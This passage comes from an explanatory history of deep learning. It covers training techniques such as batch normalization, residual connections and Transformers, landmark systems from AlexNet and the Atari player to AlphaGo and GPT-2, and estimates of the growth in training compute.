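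Good starting weights help only at the start, because training changes them. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, had the network rescale its totals throughout training. Programs usually process examples in small groups called batches. For each unit, batch normalization subtracts the batch's average total and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals are spread. If a unit's totals for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Totals of 20, 40, 60 and 80 would give the same result, so it no longer matters if the weights below grow tenfold. The network then multiplies each result by one learned number and adds another, in case a different scale works better.

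Their test was a large image network that needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.

| Version | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also with 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, but with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

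Ioffe and Szegedy reported a 14-fold speed-up, but batch normalization alone accounts for a factor of only 2.3. The rest came from changes that it made possible, including a higher learning rate and the removal of dropout, which the network no longer needed. Without batch normalization, raising the learning rate fivefold made the weights grow to infinity.

Another run tested sigmoid units, which had seemed unusable in deep networks. The original network with these units never did better than guessing among the 1,000 categories, but with batch normalization it reached 69.8 per cent accuracy, only moderately worse than with the alternative.

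A drawback of batch normalization is that the result for one example depends on the other examples in its batch. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out that the method cannot work with a batch of one. Batch normalization's inventors believed that it helped by keeping each layer's inputs stable while the layers below changed. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random shifts after the normalization, which made the inputs unstable again. The networks still trained about as well, which contradicted the inventors' explanation.

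### Residual connections

With these remedies, researchers could train networks of 20 or 30 layers, but adding more layers made the results worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that overfitting was not the cause, because the deeper networks also did worse on the training pictures. In principle, a 34-layer network should do at least as well on those pictures as an 18-layer one, since it could copy the 18 layers and use its other 16 to pass their input on unchanged, but training failed to find a solution even that good.

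Their remedy was to have each block of two or three layers pass on its input by default. In a residual network, the layers in a block compute a correction F(*x*) to the block's input *x*, and the block outputs F(*x*) + *x*. For a block to leave its input unchanged, training only has to push the layers' weights towards zero. The shortcut that carries *x* to the output has no weights of its own, so He and colleagues could compare plain and residual networks with the same number of layers and weights and practically the same computation. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures for which the network's first guess was wrong.

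| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts sped up early training but barely changed the final error. Increasing the depth from 18 to 34 layers raised the error without shortcuts but lowered it by nearly three percentage points with them. Residual networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers, with a slightly different design, had error rates of 22.85, 21.75 and 21.43 per cent. A group of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

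The shortcut also gives the error signal a direct path back. If a block's own layers would multiply the signal by 0.01, the block as a whole multiplies it by 1.01. But He and colleagues thought it unlikely that residual connections helped by solving the vanishing gradient problem, because their plain networks used batch normalization and the error signals they measured had not vanished. Training the plain networks for three times as long did not help either. They could only guess why depth had been so harmful.

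Kaiming He and colleagues also trained much deeper networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos. A plain network with 110 layers was wrong more than 60 per cent of the time, while a residual network of the same depth was wrong 6.43 per cent of the time. A residual network with 1,202 layers could still be trained to make almost no mistakes on the training photos, but it misclassified 7.93 per cent of new ones. They attributed the higher error to overfitting, since the network had 19 million weights and the dataset was small.

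### From recurrent networks to the Transformer

The vanishing gradient problem was even worse for language. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates after every word using the same weights. For the network to learn that the fiftieth word depends on the first, backpropagation has to carry the error signal back through 49 updates.

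Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network (LSTM), published in 1997, to preserve the signal. Each LSTM unit has a memory, and in the usual version it updates the memory by addition:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new information

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its previous output. If the old memory is 2, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the new information 1, the new memory is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3. A third gate controls how much of the memory the unit outputs. While the forget gate stays at 1, the signal travels back along the memory without shrinking. If the gate stays at 0.9, about half a per cent of the signal is left after 50 words.

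An LSTM still has to process words in order, which makes poor use of a GPU. Early translation networks also had to encode a whole sentence as one list of numbers before translating it. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which lets the network use every word of the original as it produces each word of the translation.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. In their network, the Transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the network compares its query with the key of every word by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. It divides each score by the square root of the length of the lists, so that the scores do not become too large for training to work well. It then turns the scores into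 shares that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. In symbols, with the queries, keys and values collected in the grids *Q*, *K* and *V*:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

Here *d* is the length of the lists and softmax is the function that produces the shares. Suppose the lists have four numbers and a word's scores with three words are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing the scores by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to each of these powers and divides by the sum, which gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the result would be about 14.2, which is closest to 10, the value of the best match.

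Each layer computes attention eight times in parallel with different weights, so a word's representation can draw on several other words in different ways. Attention alone ignores word order, so the network also adds numbers that encode each word's position.

Any two words are one step apart in a Transformer, however far apart they are in the sentence, and in training the network processes all the words at once. But each layer has to compare every word with every other, so the amount of arithmetic grows with *n*²*d* for *n* words, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each word. In a recurrent layer it grows with *nd*². With *d* = 512, attention takes about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-word document.

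The researchers tested the Transformer on two standard translation tasks, scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

| System | English to German | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier single model | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier group of models | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
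| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The small Transformer trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs. It beat every earlier system at English-to-German translation and used about a seventh of the computation of Google's recurrent system. The large version took three and a half days to train.

The results for French were less clear. The small Transformer scored 38.1, below several older systems. The paper gives the large one's score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another. The best earlier group of models had scored 41.29, so only the higher figure would be a record, but the large Transformer used only about a fiftieth of that group's training compute. The older scores came from other teams, which had tuned their systems differently, so this comparison was less controlled than the one between plain and residual networks.

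Vaswani and colleagues also changed one part of the small Transformer at a time. Removing dropout lowered its score by 1.2 BLEU points, and using one set of attention weights instead of eight lowered it by 0.9. The design depended on most of the earlier remedies, since every layer had residual connections, rectified units, dropout and normalization that works on one example at a time.

### Old ideas and lasting ones

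Nearly all of these methods had precursors, and several later gave way to something else.

| Method | Earlier version | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer pretraining | Networks built one layer at a time (1990, 1996) | Abandoned |
| Scaled starting weights | Advice from LeCun and colleagues (1998) | Kept, with variants |
| Rectified units | Recurrent models in the 1990s | Kept; language models often use smoother relatives |
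| Dropout | Averaging models trained on random samples (1996) | Often switched off when data are plentiful |
| Batch normalization | Normalizing a network's inputs (1998) | Common for images; language models normalize each example separately |
| Residual connections | Direct links from input to output (1990s) | Kept almost everywhere |

The 2010 rule for setting starting weights is the clearest example of an old idea. For layers of equal size, it gives the variance that LeCun and colleagues had recommended in 1998. Residual connections are closer to a new idea, although highway networks, published at about the same time, also had shortcuts, with gates modelled on those in the LSTM.

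Hardware does not fully explain the progress in training deep networks. The plain 34-layer network, trained on a million labelled pictures with fast GPUs, did worse than a network half as deep, even with three times the usual training. Adding shortcuts, which required almost no extra computation, solved the problem. It seems that hardware and data made the old methods good enough for networks of five to ten layers, but that networks of a hundred layers needed new methods.

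Dropout can be unnecessary when there is plenty of training data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on large amounts of web text, where overfitting is minimal, and found that their LSTMs did better with dropout switched off. Companies still pretrain language models on unlabelled text before teaching them particular tasks, but they now train all the layers together by backpropagation.

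### How far a single comparison carries

A controlled comparison can show that a change caused an improvement in one network on one task. The comparison of plain and residual networks does this very well. But at 18 layers the benefit was 0.06 percentage points, and a researcher who tested only that depth might have given up on the idea.

The benefits of different improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computation each of several changes to language models saved. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. The benefits of batch normalization and dropout overlapped in the same way, so combining the gains reported in separate papers will overstate progress.

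Small experiments can also underestimate the benefit of a change. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute, so comparing the two only on small models would have understated the advantage at larger scales. Most of the other changes they tested helped about equally at every size.

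## Systems whose performance surprised researchers

Most researchers, and nearly all of the public, learned about deep learning from a few complete systems that did much better than they expected. Controlled experiments isolate one change at a time, but these systems combined new hardware, more data and better methods, so researchers cannot tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. A single success can still prove that something is possible. Whether it should have surprised people depends on how good earlier systems were and what anyone had predicted beforehand.

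### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

For decades, speech recognisers had combined two models. A hidden Markov model tracked which sounds can follow which, and a Gaussian mixture model scored how well each short slice of a recording matched each sound. Around 1990 researchers tried neural networks for the scoring, but they could train only one hidden layer, and the networks improved recognition too little to replace the mixture models.

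In 2009 Hinton's group in Toronto used GPUs and layer-by-layer pretraining to train networks with up to eight hidden layers on TIMIT, a small speech benchmark. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury recall in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that the results were only slightly better than the best earlier system's. Microsoft's researchers pursued the approach because the new system made very different mistakes from the earlier one. Hinton was more impressed and, according to Understanding AI, said that he told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards and then asked the company for a free one, which it refused.

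Deep networks greatly improved speech recognition on Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a deep network trained on 309 hours of speech got 18.5 per cent of the words wrong, compared with 27.4 per cent for the older design trained on the same recordings. The older design needed 2,000 hours of recordings and several passes over each test conversation to reach 18.6 per cent.

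Tests of simpler networks on Switchboard help explain the gain. All the networks in the table started with roughly 45 million weights.

| System | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 29.4% |
| The same, with neighbouring slices of sound as extra input | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 19.6% |
| The same, after two refinements | 18.5% |

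A network with one hidden layer did worse than the mixture models until it received more of the surrounding sound. Adding more layers then cut the error rate by another six percentage points. Pretraining, which had brought researchers back to deep networks, lowered it by less than one point.

Error rates fell more on Switchboard than on the other benchmarks. On broadcast news the rate fell only from 18.8 to 17.5 per cent, and on YouTube videos from 52.3 to 47.6 per cent. On Google's voice input it fell from 16.0 to 12.3 per cent, even though the older system had far more training data.

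Few specialists had expected these gains. Hinton and colleagues wrote that Gaussian mixtures were so successful that any new method had difficulty beating them. Groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM wrote the review together, a sign of how quickly opinion had changed. They were describing their own systems, but three companies had found gains on different recordings, which makes the results hard to dismiss.

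### AlexNet, 2012

Speech specialists had begun to change their minds before a result in the annual ImageNet contest persuaded almost everyone else. Programs in the contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and the error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The winning error rates were 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011.

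In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest with a network later called AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up had 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the contest would have shown no progress that year.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe training an eight-layer convolutional network with 60 million weights on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards for five to six days. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half of the network on each and let the halves exchange results at certain layers. To enlarge the training set, they cut random patches from each picture and mirrored them, which gave 2,048 versions of each.

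The winning error rate somewhat overstates how well this network performed on its own, because it came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures. A single network trained only on the contest's pictures had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, which would still have won by eight points. Five such networks together had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, the figure that some histories give for AlexNet.

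The three researchers tested several components separately, mostly on pictures from the 2010 contest. The table shows how each one affected the error rate when only the first guess counts.

| Change | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Larger network on two GPUs, instead of one with half as many filters per convolutional layer on one GPU | 1.7 points |
| Averaging the answers for ten patches of each test picture | 1.5 points |
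| Scaling down units whose neighbours are very active | 1.4 points |
| Randomly altering the colours of training pictures | Over 1 point |
| Summarising nearby outputs over overlapping regions | 0.4 points |

Removing any of the middle layers raised the error by about two points, although no convolutional layer held more than 1 per cent of the weights. The full network's error on the same measure was 37.5 per cent, 8.2 points lower than the 45.7 per cent of the best earlier published method, so no single component in the table accounts for the improvement.

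The tests provide the least evidence about the components that probably mattered most. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked rectified units first in importance, but measured their benefit only on a small network, which learned six times faster with them. They reported that the large network overfitted substantially without dropout or without the random patches, but gave no error rates for either case. They did not vary the number of training pictures either, but predicted that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results.

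The victory astonished the contest's organiser, Fei-Fei Li, who recalled that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". LeCun, whose networks of the 1990s had a similar design, stood up after Krizhevsky's talk and called the result proof. Google bought the three researchers' company within months for $44 million. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 already used deep convolutional networks. The winning error rate fell to 6.7 per cent in 2014, 3.57 per cent in 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with about 5 per cent for a trained person.

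People who followed other contests had less reason for surprise. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Schmidhuber, claiming credit for his group, points out that its GPU-trained networks had already won a traffic-sign contest in 2011, making half as many errors as people did. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) adds that nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. The sudden drop in the winning error therefore shows when someone first tried a deep network on this benchmark, and such networks may have been good enough to win earlier.

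### DeepMind's Atari player, 2013 to 2015

AlexNet learned from pictures that people had labelled. DeepMind, a London company, wanted a network that learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks on seven video games for the Atari 2600, a console from the late 1970s. The program received only the screen image, changes in the score, the list of possible actions and a signal that the game had ended.

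The network takes in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and gives out one number per action, an estimate of the points that will follow if the program takes that action now and plays well afterwards. Later points count for slightly less. For training, the program compares each estimate with a target:

target = points just gained + *γ* × best estimate on the next screen

Here *γ* is a number just below 1 that discounts later points. Suppose the program gains 1 point, *γ* is 0.9 and the highest estimate on the next screen is 5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network estimated 4, backpropagation adjusts the weights to raise that estimate. Repeated updates gradually raise the estimates for earlier moves that led to a reward.

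Consecutive screens look almost the same, and training on them in order can make the program's estimates unstable. The program therefore stored its last million screens and trained on random samples of them. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely without this memory.

The table compares average scores in 2013. The last column uses the scale DeepMind later adopted, on which random play is 0 per cent and the human player is 100 per cent.

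| Game | Best earlier learning method | DeepMind | Human expert | DeepMind relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The program lost to the human at four of the seven games, and the median of the last column is 53 per cent, although the mean is above the human's level at 143 per cent. It did worst at games that require planning far ahead. It also trained on ten million frames, which is 46 hours of play at 60 frames a second, while the human had practised each game for about two hours.

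DeepMind used the same design and settings for every Atari game, with one exception. The program normally looked at every fourth frame, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so for that game it looked at every third. By 2015 the company had extended the test to 49 games. The program beat earlier learning methods at 43 of them and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's level at over half. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back.

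Researchers had reasons to expect failure. In the 1990s the program TD-Gammon learned to play superb backgammon with a small neural network, but attempts to repeat this with chess, Go and draughts were less successful. According to Mnih and colleagues, many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Theorists had also shown that TD-Gammon's kind of learning could fail to converge when it used a neural network. Walsh (2015), in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, called Mnih and colleagues' 2015 paper groundbreaking and was particularly impressed that the program started without any knowledge of bats, balls or lasers.

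Progress after that was quick but uneven. By early 2016 the median score across games was well above the human level and the mean was about 600 per cent. A few games took longer, and *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on a full set of 57 games to 2020.

### AlphaGo, 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves, compared with about 10¹²⁴ in chess. Chess programs can also judge a position fairly well by counting pieces, but nobody had found a comparable rule for Go.

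*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. The first, a 13-layer policy network, learned from 30 million positions in games played on an online Go server. It predicted the human player's next move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself and learned to favour moves that led to wins.

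The value network learned to predict the winner from a position. The researchers first trained it on every position from complete human games, and it memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. They then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. After training on these positions, the value network's error was 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data.

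During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to explore possible continuations. At each step it followed the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to

*P* / (1 + *N*)

where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a probability of 0.4 starts with a bonus proportional to 0.4, which falls to 0.1 after three tries, so the search begins with moves a human might play and then turns to others. When it reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played out to the end, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. An estimate of 0.6 and a win would give 0.8.

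AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs while running on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs. In October 2015, a larger version with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, though he won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. In March 2016, an improved AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

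### Did AlphaGo come ten years early?

Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had believed a victory over a professional Go player was "at least a decade away". In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) repeats that AlphaGo arrived a decade before many experts thought possible.

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, checked this claim shortly before the match with Lee Sedol and found little evidence for it. Nobody had rigorously surveyed Go experts, and the recorded forecasts differed.

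| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer, 2011 | Extrapolated past progress to superhuman play in four years | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the program Crazy Stone, 2014 | Perhaps ten years until a program beat a professional without a handicap | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, poker researcher, 2015 | At most five years to superhuman play | By 2020 |

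Coulom's guess supports the popular claim, and he knew computer Go as well as anyone. But Yamashita's predicted date was about a year too early, and the result came years before Bowling's limit. Brundage had also publicly called Coulom too pessimistic before the result came out.

Go programs had been improving for decades. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first one to 1968. Progress is easiest to measure in handicap stones, the free moves given to the weaker player at the start. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* records that a program with an 11-stone handicap beat two of three trainee professionals in 1997. By 2013, according to the publisher O'Reilly, Crazy Stone could beat a top-ranked professional when given four stones.

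That is a gain of seven stones in 16 years. At the same rate, the last four stones would have taken about nine more years, until 2022, which makes Coulom's guess look reasonable. But progress sped up in the late 2000s, when programmers adopted the kind of randomised search that AlphaGo also used, and slowed again shortly before AlphaGo. Yamashita extrapolated from 2011, after the speed-up, and so arrived at a much earlier date.

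Go programs were already improving quickly again when DeepMind published its result. A small team at Facebook had added neural networks to its program and gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months. In January 2016, an experimental version of the leading program Zen briefly reached 7-dan on an online Go server, near the top of the amateur scale. It reportedly used neural networks too. Even without DeepMind, other programs would probably have reached professional level within a few years.

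Hardware accounts for much of AlphaGo's remaining lead. With one GPU, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, with an Elo rating of about 2,200. The largest version, with 280 GPUs and 1,920 processors, was rated well over 3,000. A gap of 230 points gives the stronger player a 79 per cent chance of winning and corresponds to roughly one amateur rank, so the extra hardware was worth at least three ranks. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while its rivals had one or two.

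Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend, and that even this was uncertain after allowing for the extra hardware, data and effort. That seems right. The same analysis also produced a good forecast of the coming match against Lee Sedol. Brundage used the relation between GPUs and playing strength to estimate the effect of the match's longer thinking time, predicted that AlphaGo would play at about Lee's level, and gave it a very good chance of winning.

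### AlphaGo Zero, 2017

Brundage had left open how much AlphaGo's performance depended on its collection of human games. DeepMind answered this in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It used one network both to suggest moves and to judge positions, whereas the original AlphaGo used separate networks (World Economic Forum, 2017). The search found better moves than the network suggested, and the network then learned to suggest those moves, which made the next search stronger.

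DeepMind's paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It played those games on one machine with four of Google's TPUs, but training took far more hardware. During training, it played 4.9 million games against itself, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At that speed, one machine would need more than 12 years to play that many games if each lasted 200 moves.

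AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can learn to outplay the best humans without any human examples, at least in a game. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a computer can generate as many correctly labelled games as its computing time allows.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a Transformer with 1.5 billion weights that had been trained only to predict the next piece of text. Its training data were 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 7 billion words, from about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had approved of. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, did not report the hardware or the training time.

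OpenAI tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been specially trained to do. It set records on seven of eight benchmarks for predicting text. It scored 70.7 per cent on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, about seven points above the previous record. At answering questions about a passage, it roughly matched some systems that had trained on 127,000 examples. It did poorly on other tasks. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it correctly answered only about 4 per cent of a set of factual questions.

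GPT-2's fluent writing attracted more attention than its scores. In a sample published by OpenAI, GPT-2 wrote a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and stayed on topic for several paragraphs. OpenAI said it had picked the story from ten attempts.

OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released the smallest of four versions in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

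| Month in 2019 | Weights in the model released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Many researchers objected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to gain publicity, and that outsiders could not check results without the model. In August two graduate students at Brown University released a copy of similar size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This suggests that withholding the model could delay misuse by only a few months. When OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

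Unlike in the earlier cases, GPT-2's own developers were publicly alarmed. They worried about how people would use the system rather than about losing control of it. The staged release is also weak evidence of danger, since nobody could compare it with the outcome of an immediate release.

### What choosing the successes hides

These systems are famous because they succeeded. If researchers attempt a hundred difficult tasks and unexpectedly succeed at five, the reports on those five look the same as they would if ninety attempts had succeeded. Estimating the general pace of progress therefore requires counting the failures too.

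Many AI projects failed in the same years. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company then tried to adapt it to advise cancer doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on one such project and shelved it before using it on patients. In 2016 Ford promised a fleet of fully self-driving taxis by 2021. It did not deliver them, and in 2022 it closed the company that was developing the technology. Anyone who had relied on confident predictions in medicine or driving would have concluded that AI was moving more slowly than experts expected.

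Accounts of surprise have a similar bias. After a striking result, journalists ask experts what they had expected, and they tend to favor the most mistaken forecast because it makes the best story. The three Go forecasts are more informative because they all predate the victory. Surveys that ask many researchers in advance when they expect a result are better still.

### Did narrow successes add up to general ability?

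Other critics accepted the results but denied that they brought general intelligence any closer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, made the best-known version of this argument in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He argued that deep networks needed enormous amounts of data, could not transfer what they had learned to new situations, and could not reliably reason about cause and effect. He asked whether progress in the field was about to stall, and thought human-level AI would require combining networks with other methods, such as programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

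Breakout was one of Marcus's main examples. DeepMind's program had apparently learned which movements worked on particular screens, although observers had described it as discovering that it should dig a tunnel through the wall. When Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious tested a newer DeepMind method in *Schema Networks* (2017), its performance collapsed after changes as small as moving the paddle slightly higher, which a person who understood walls and tunnels would hardly have noticed.

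François Chollet, then at Google, made the point more generally in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With unlimited training data, developers can get a system to any level of skill at a fixed task, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks instead. By that standard, the Atari player did badly even at the games it won, because it needed 46 hours of practice.

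Defenders of deep learning replied that the methods were general even if each trained system was not. Kumaran and Hassabis had called the Atari player a "general purpose learning agent" because one design learned dozens of games. In December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same procedure. But each game still needed a network trained from scratch, and a network that mastered Go could not play chess, so the defenders had not answered the objection about transfer. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, also complained that Marcus had barely discussed successes such as translation.

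GPT-2 was a single trained network that could attempt translation, summarization and question answering without retraining, but it was still easy to make it fail. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), Marcus asked it to continue a passage in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. Its continuation put seventeen frogs on the log. When the prompt described someone who had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, the output placed the clothes at the person's mother's house.

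By 2026 general-purpose models answer such questions without difficulty, and a single model can write software, prove theorems, translate, and interpret pictures. Marcus was wrong to suggest in 2018 that deep learning was near a wall. Some of his individual criticisms still apply, since models need far more text than a person could read in a lifetime and give false answers with confidence. Many of the strongest systems also combine a network with search, calculators or programs that check its work, which is closer to the mixture Marcus recommended than to a network alone.

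Both sides had misjudged where generality would come from. Developers achieved it by training one network on text about nearly everything, not by joining a Go player to an Atari player. OpenAI had begun to do this with GPT-2, the system in this group with the least impressive scores on many individual tasks. Learning by trial and error became important again later, when developers used it to improve language models at mathematics and programming.

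## Statistical accounts of what drove progress

A few famous successes cannot show how fast a whole field moved or why. From 2018 on, several groups fitted trends to figures from dozens or hundreds of published systems. They estimated how quickly training compute had grown and how much less of it newer methods needed for the same result. Their estimates differ by large factors, mostly because they compared different systems.

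### Estimating training compute

Few papers report training compute, so researchers have to reconstruct it. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used two methods, one of which was to count operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiplications to process a picture, each followed by an addition, which doubles the count. Working back through the network during training triples it. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million pictures and went through them 90 times, so the total is 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

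The other way to estimate training compute starts with the hardware. AlexNet trained for about five and a half days on two cards, each capable of at most 1.58 trillion FLOP a second. Amodei and Hernandez assumed that the cards ran at a third of that speed, which gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two methods do not always agree this closely, and Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three. That is enough, because training compute rose about 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase.

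They fitted this trend to 15 systems, chosen partly because they had used a lot of computation for their time. Some important work used little computation. DeepMind's Atari player, for example, used about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's training compute, by the estimates in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of the post. In 2019 OpenAI added systems going back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. AI's booms and slumps hardly show up in the pre-2012 data.

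Amodei and Hernandez could not say how long the trend would last, but they thought that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start work on safety and misuse at once. Because they gave the trend as their reason, this is direct evidence that a measured technical advance worried some researchers. They worked at a company that was itself building AI systems, and their post ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there.

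### Why the doubling times disagree

Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the growth in training compute had stopped at almost the moment OpenAI announced it. The compute used in the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a system trained with about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

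*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers a much larger collection of 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, improve on earlier results and be notable in some way, such as by having more than 1,000 citations. The last column of the table shows what each rate would amount to over ten years.

| Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
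|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 50-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 2.2 million-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 4,500-fold |
| OpenAI, largest systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 42 billion-fold |

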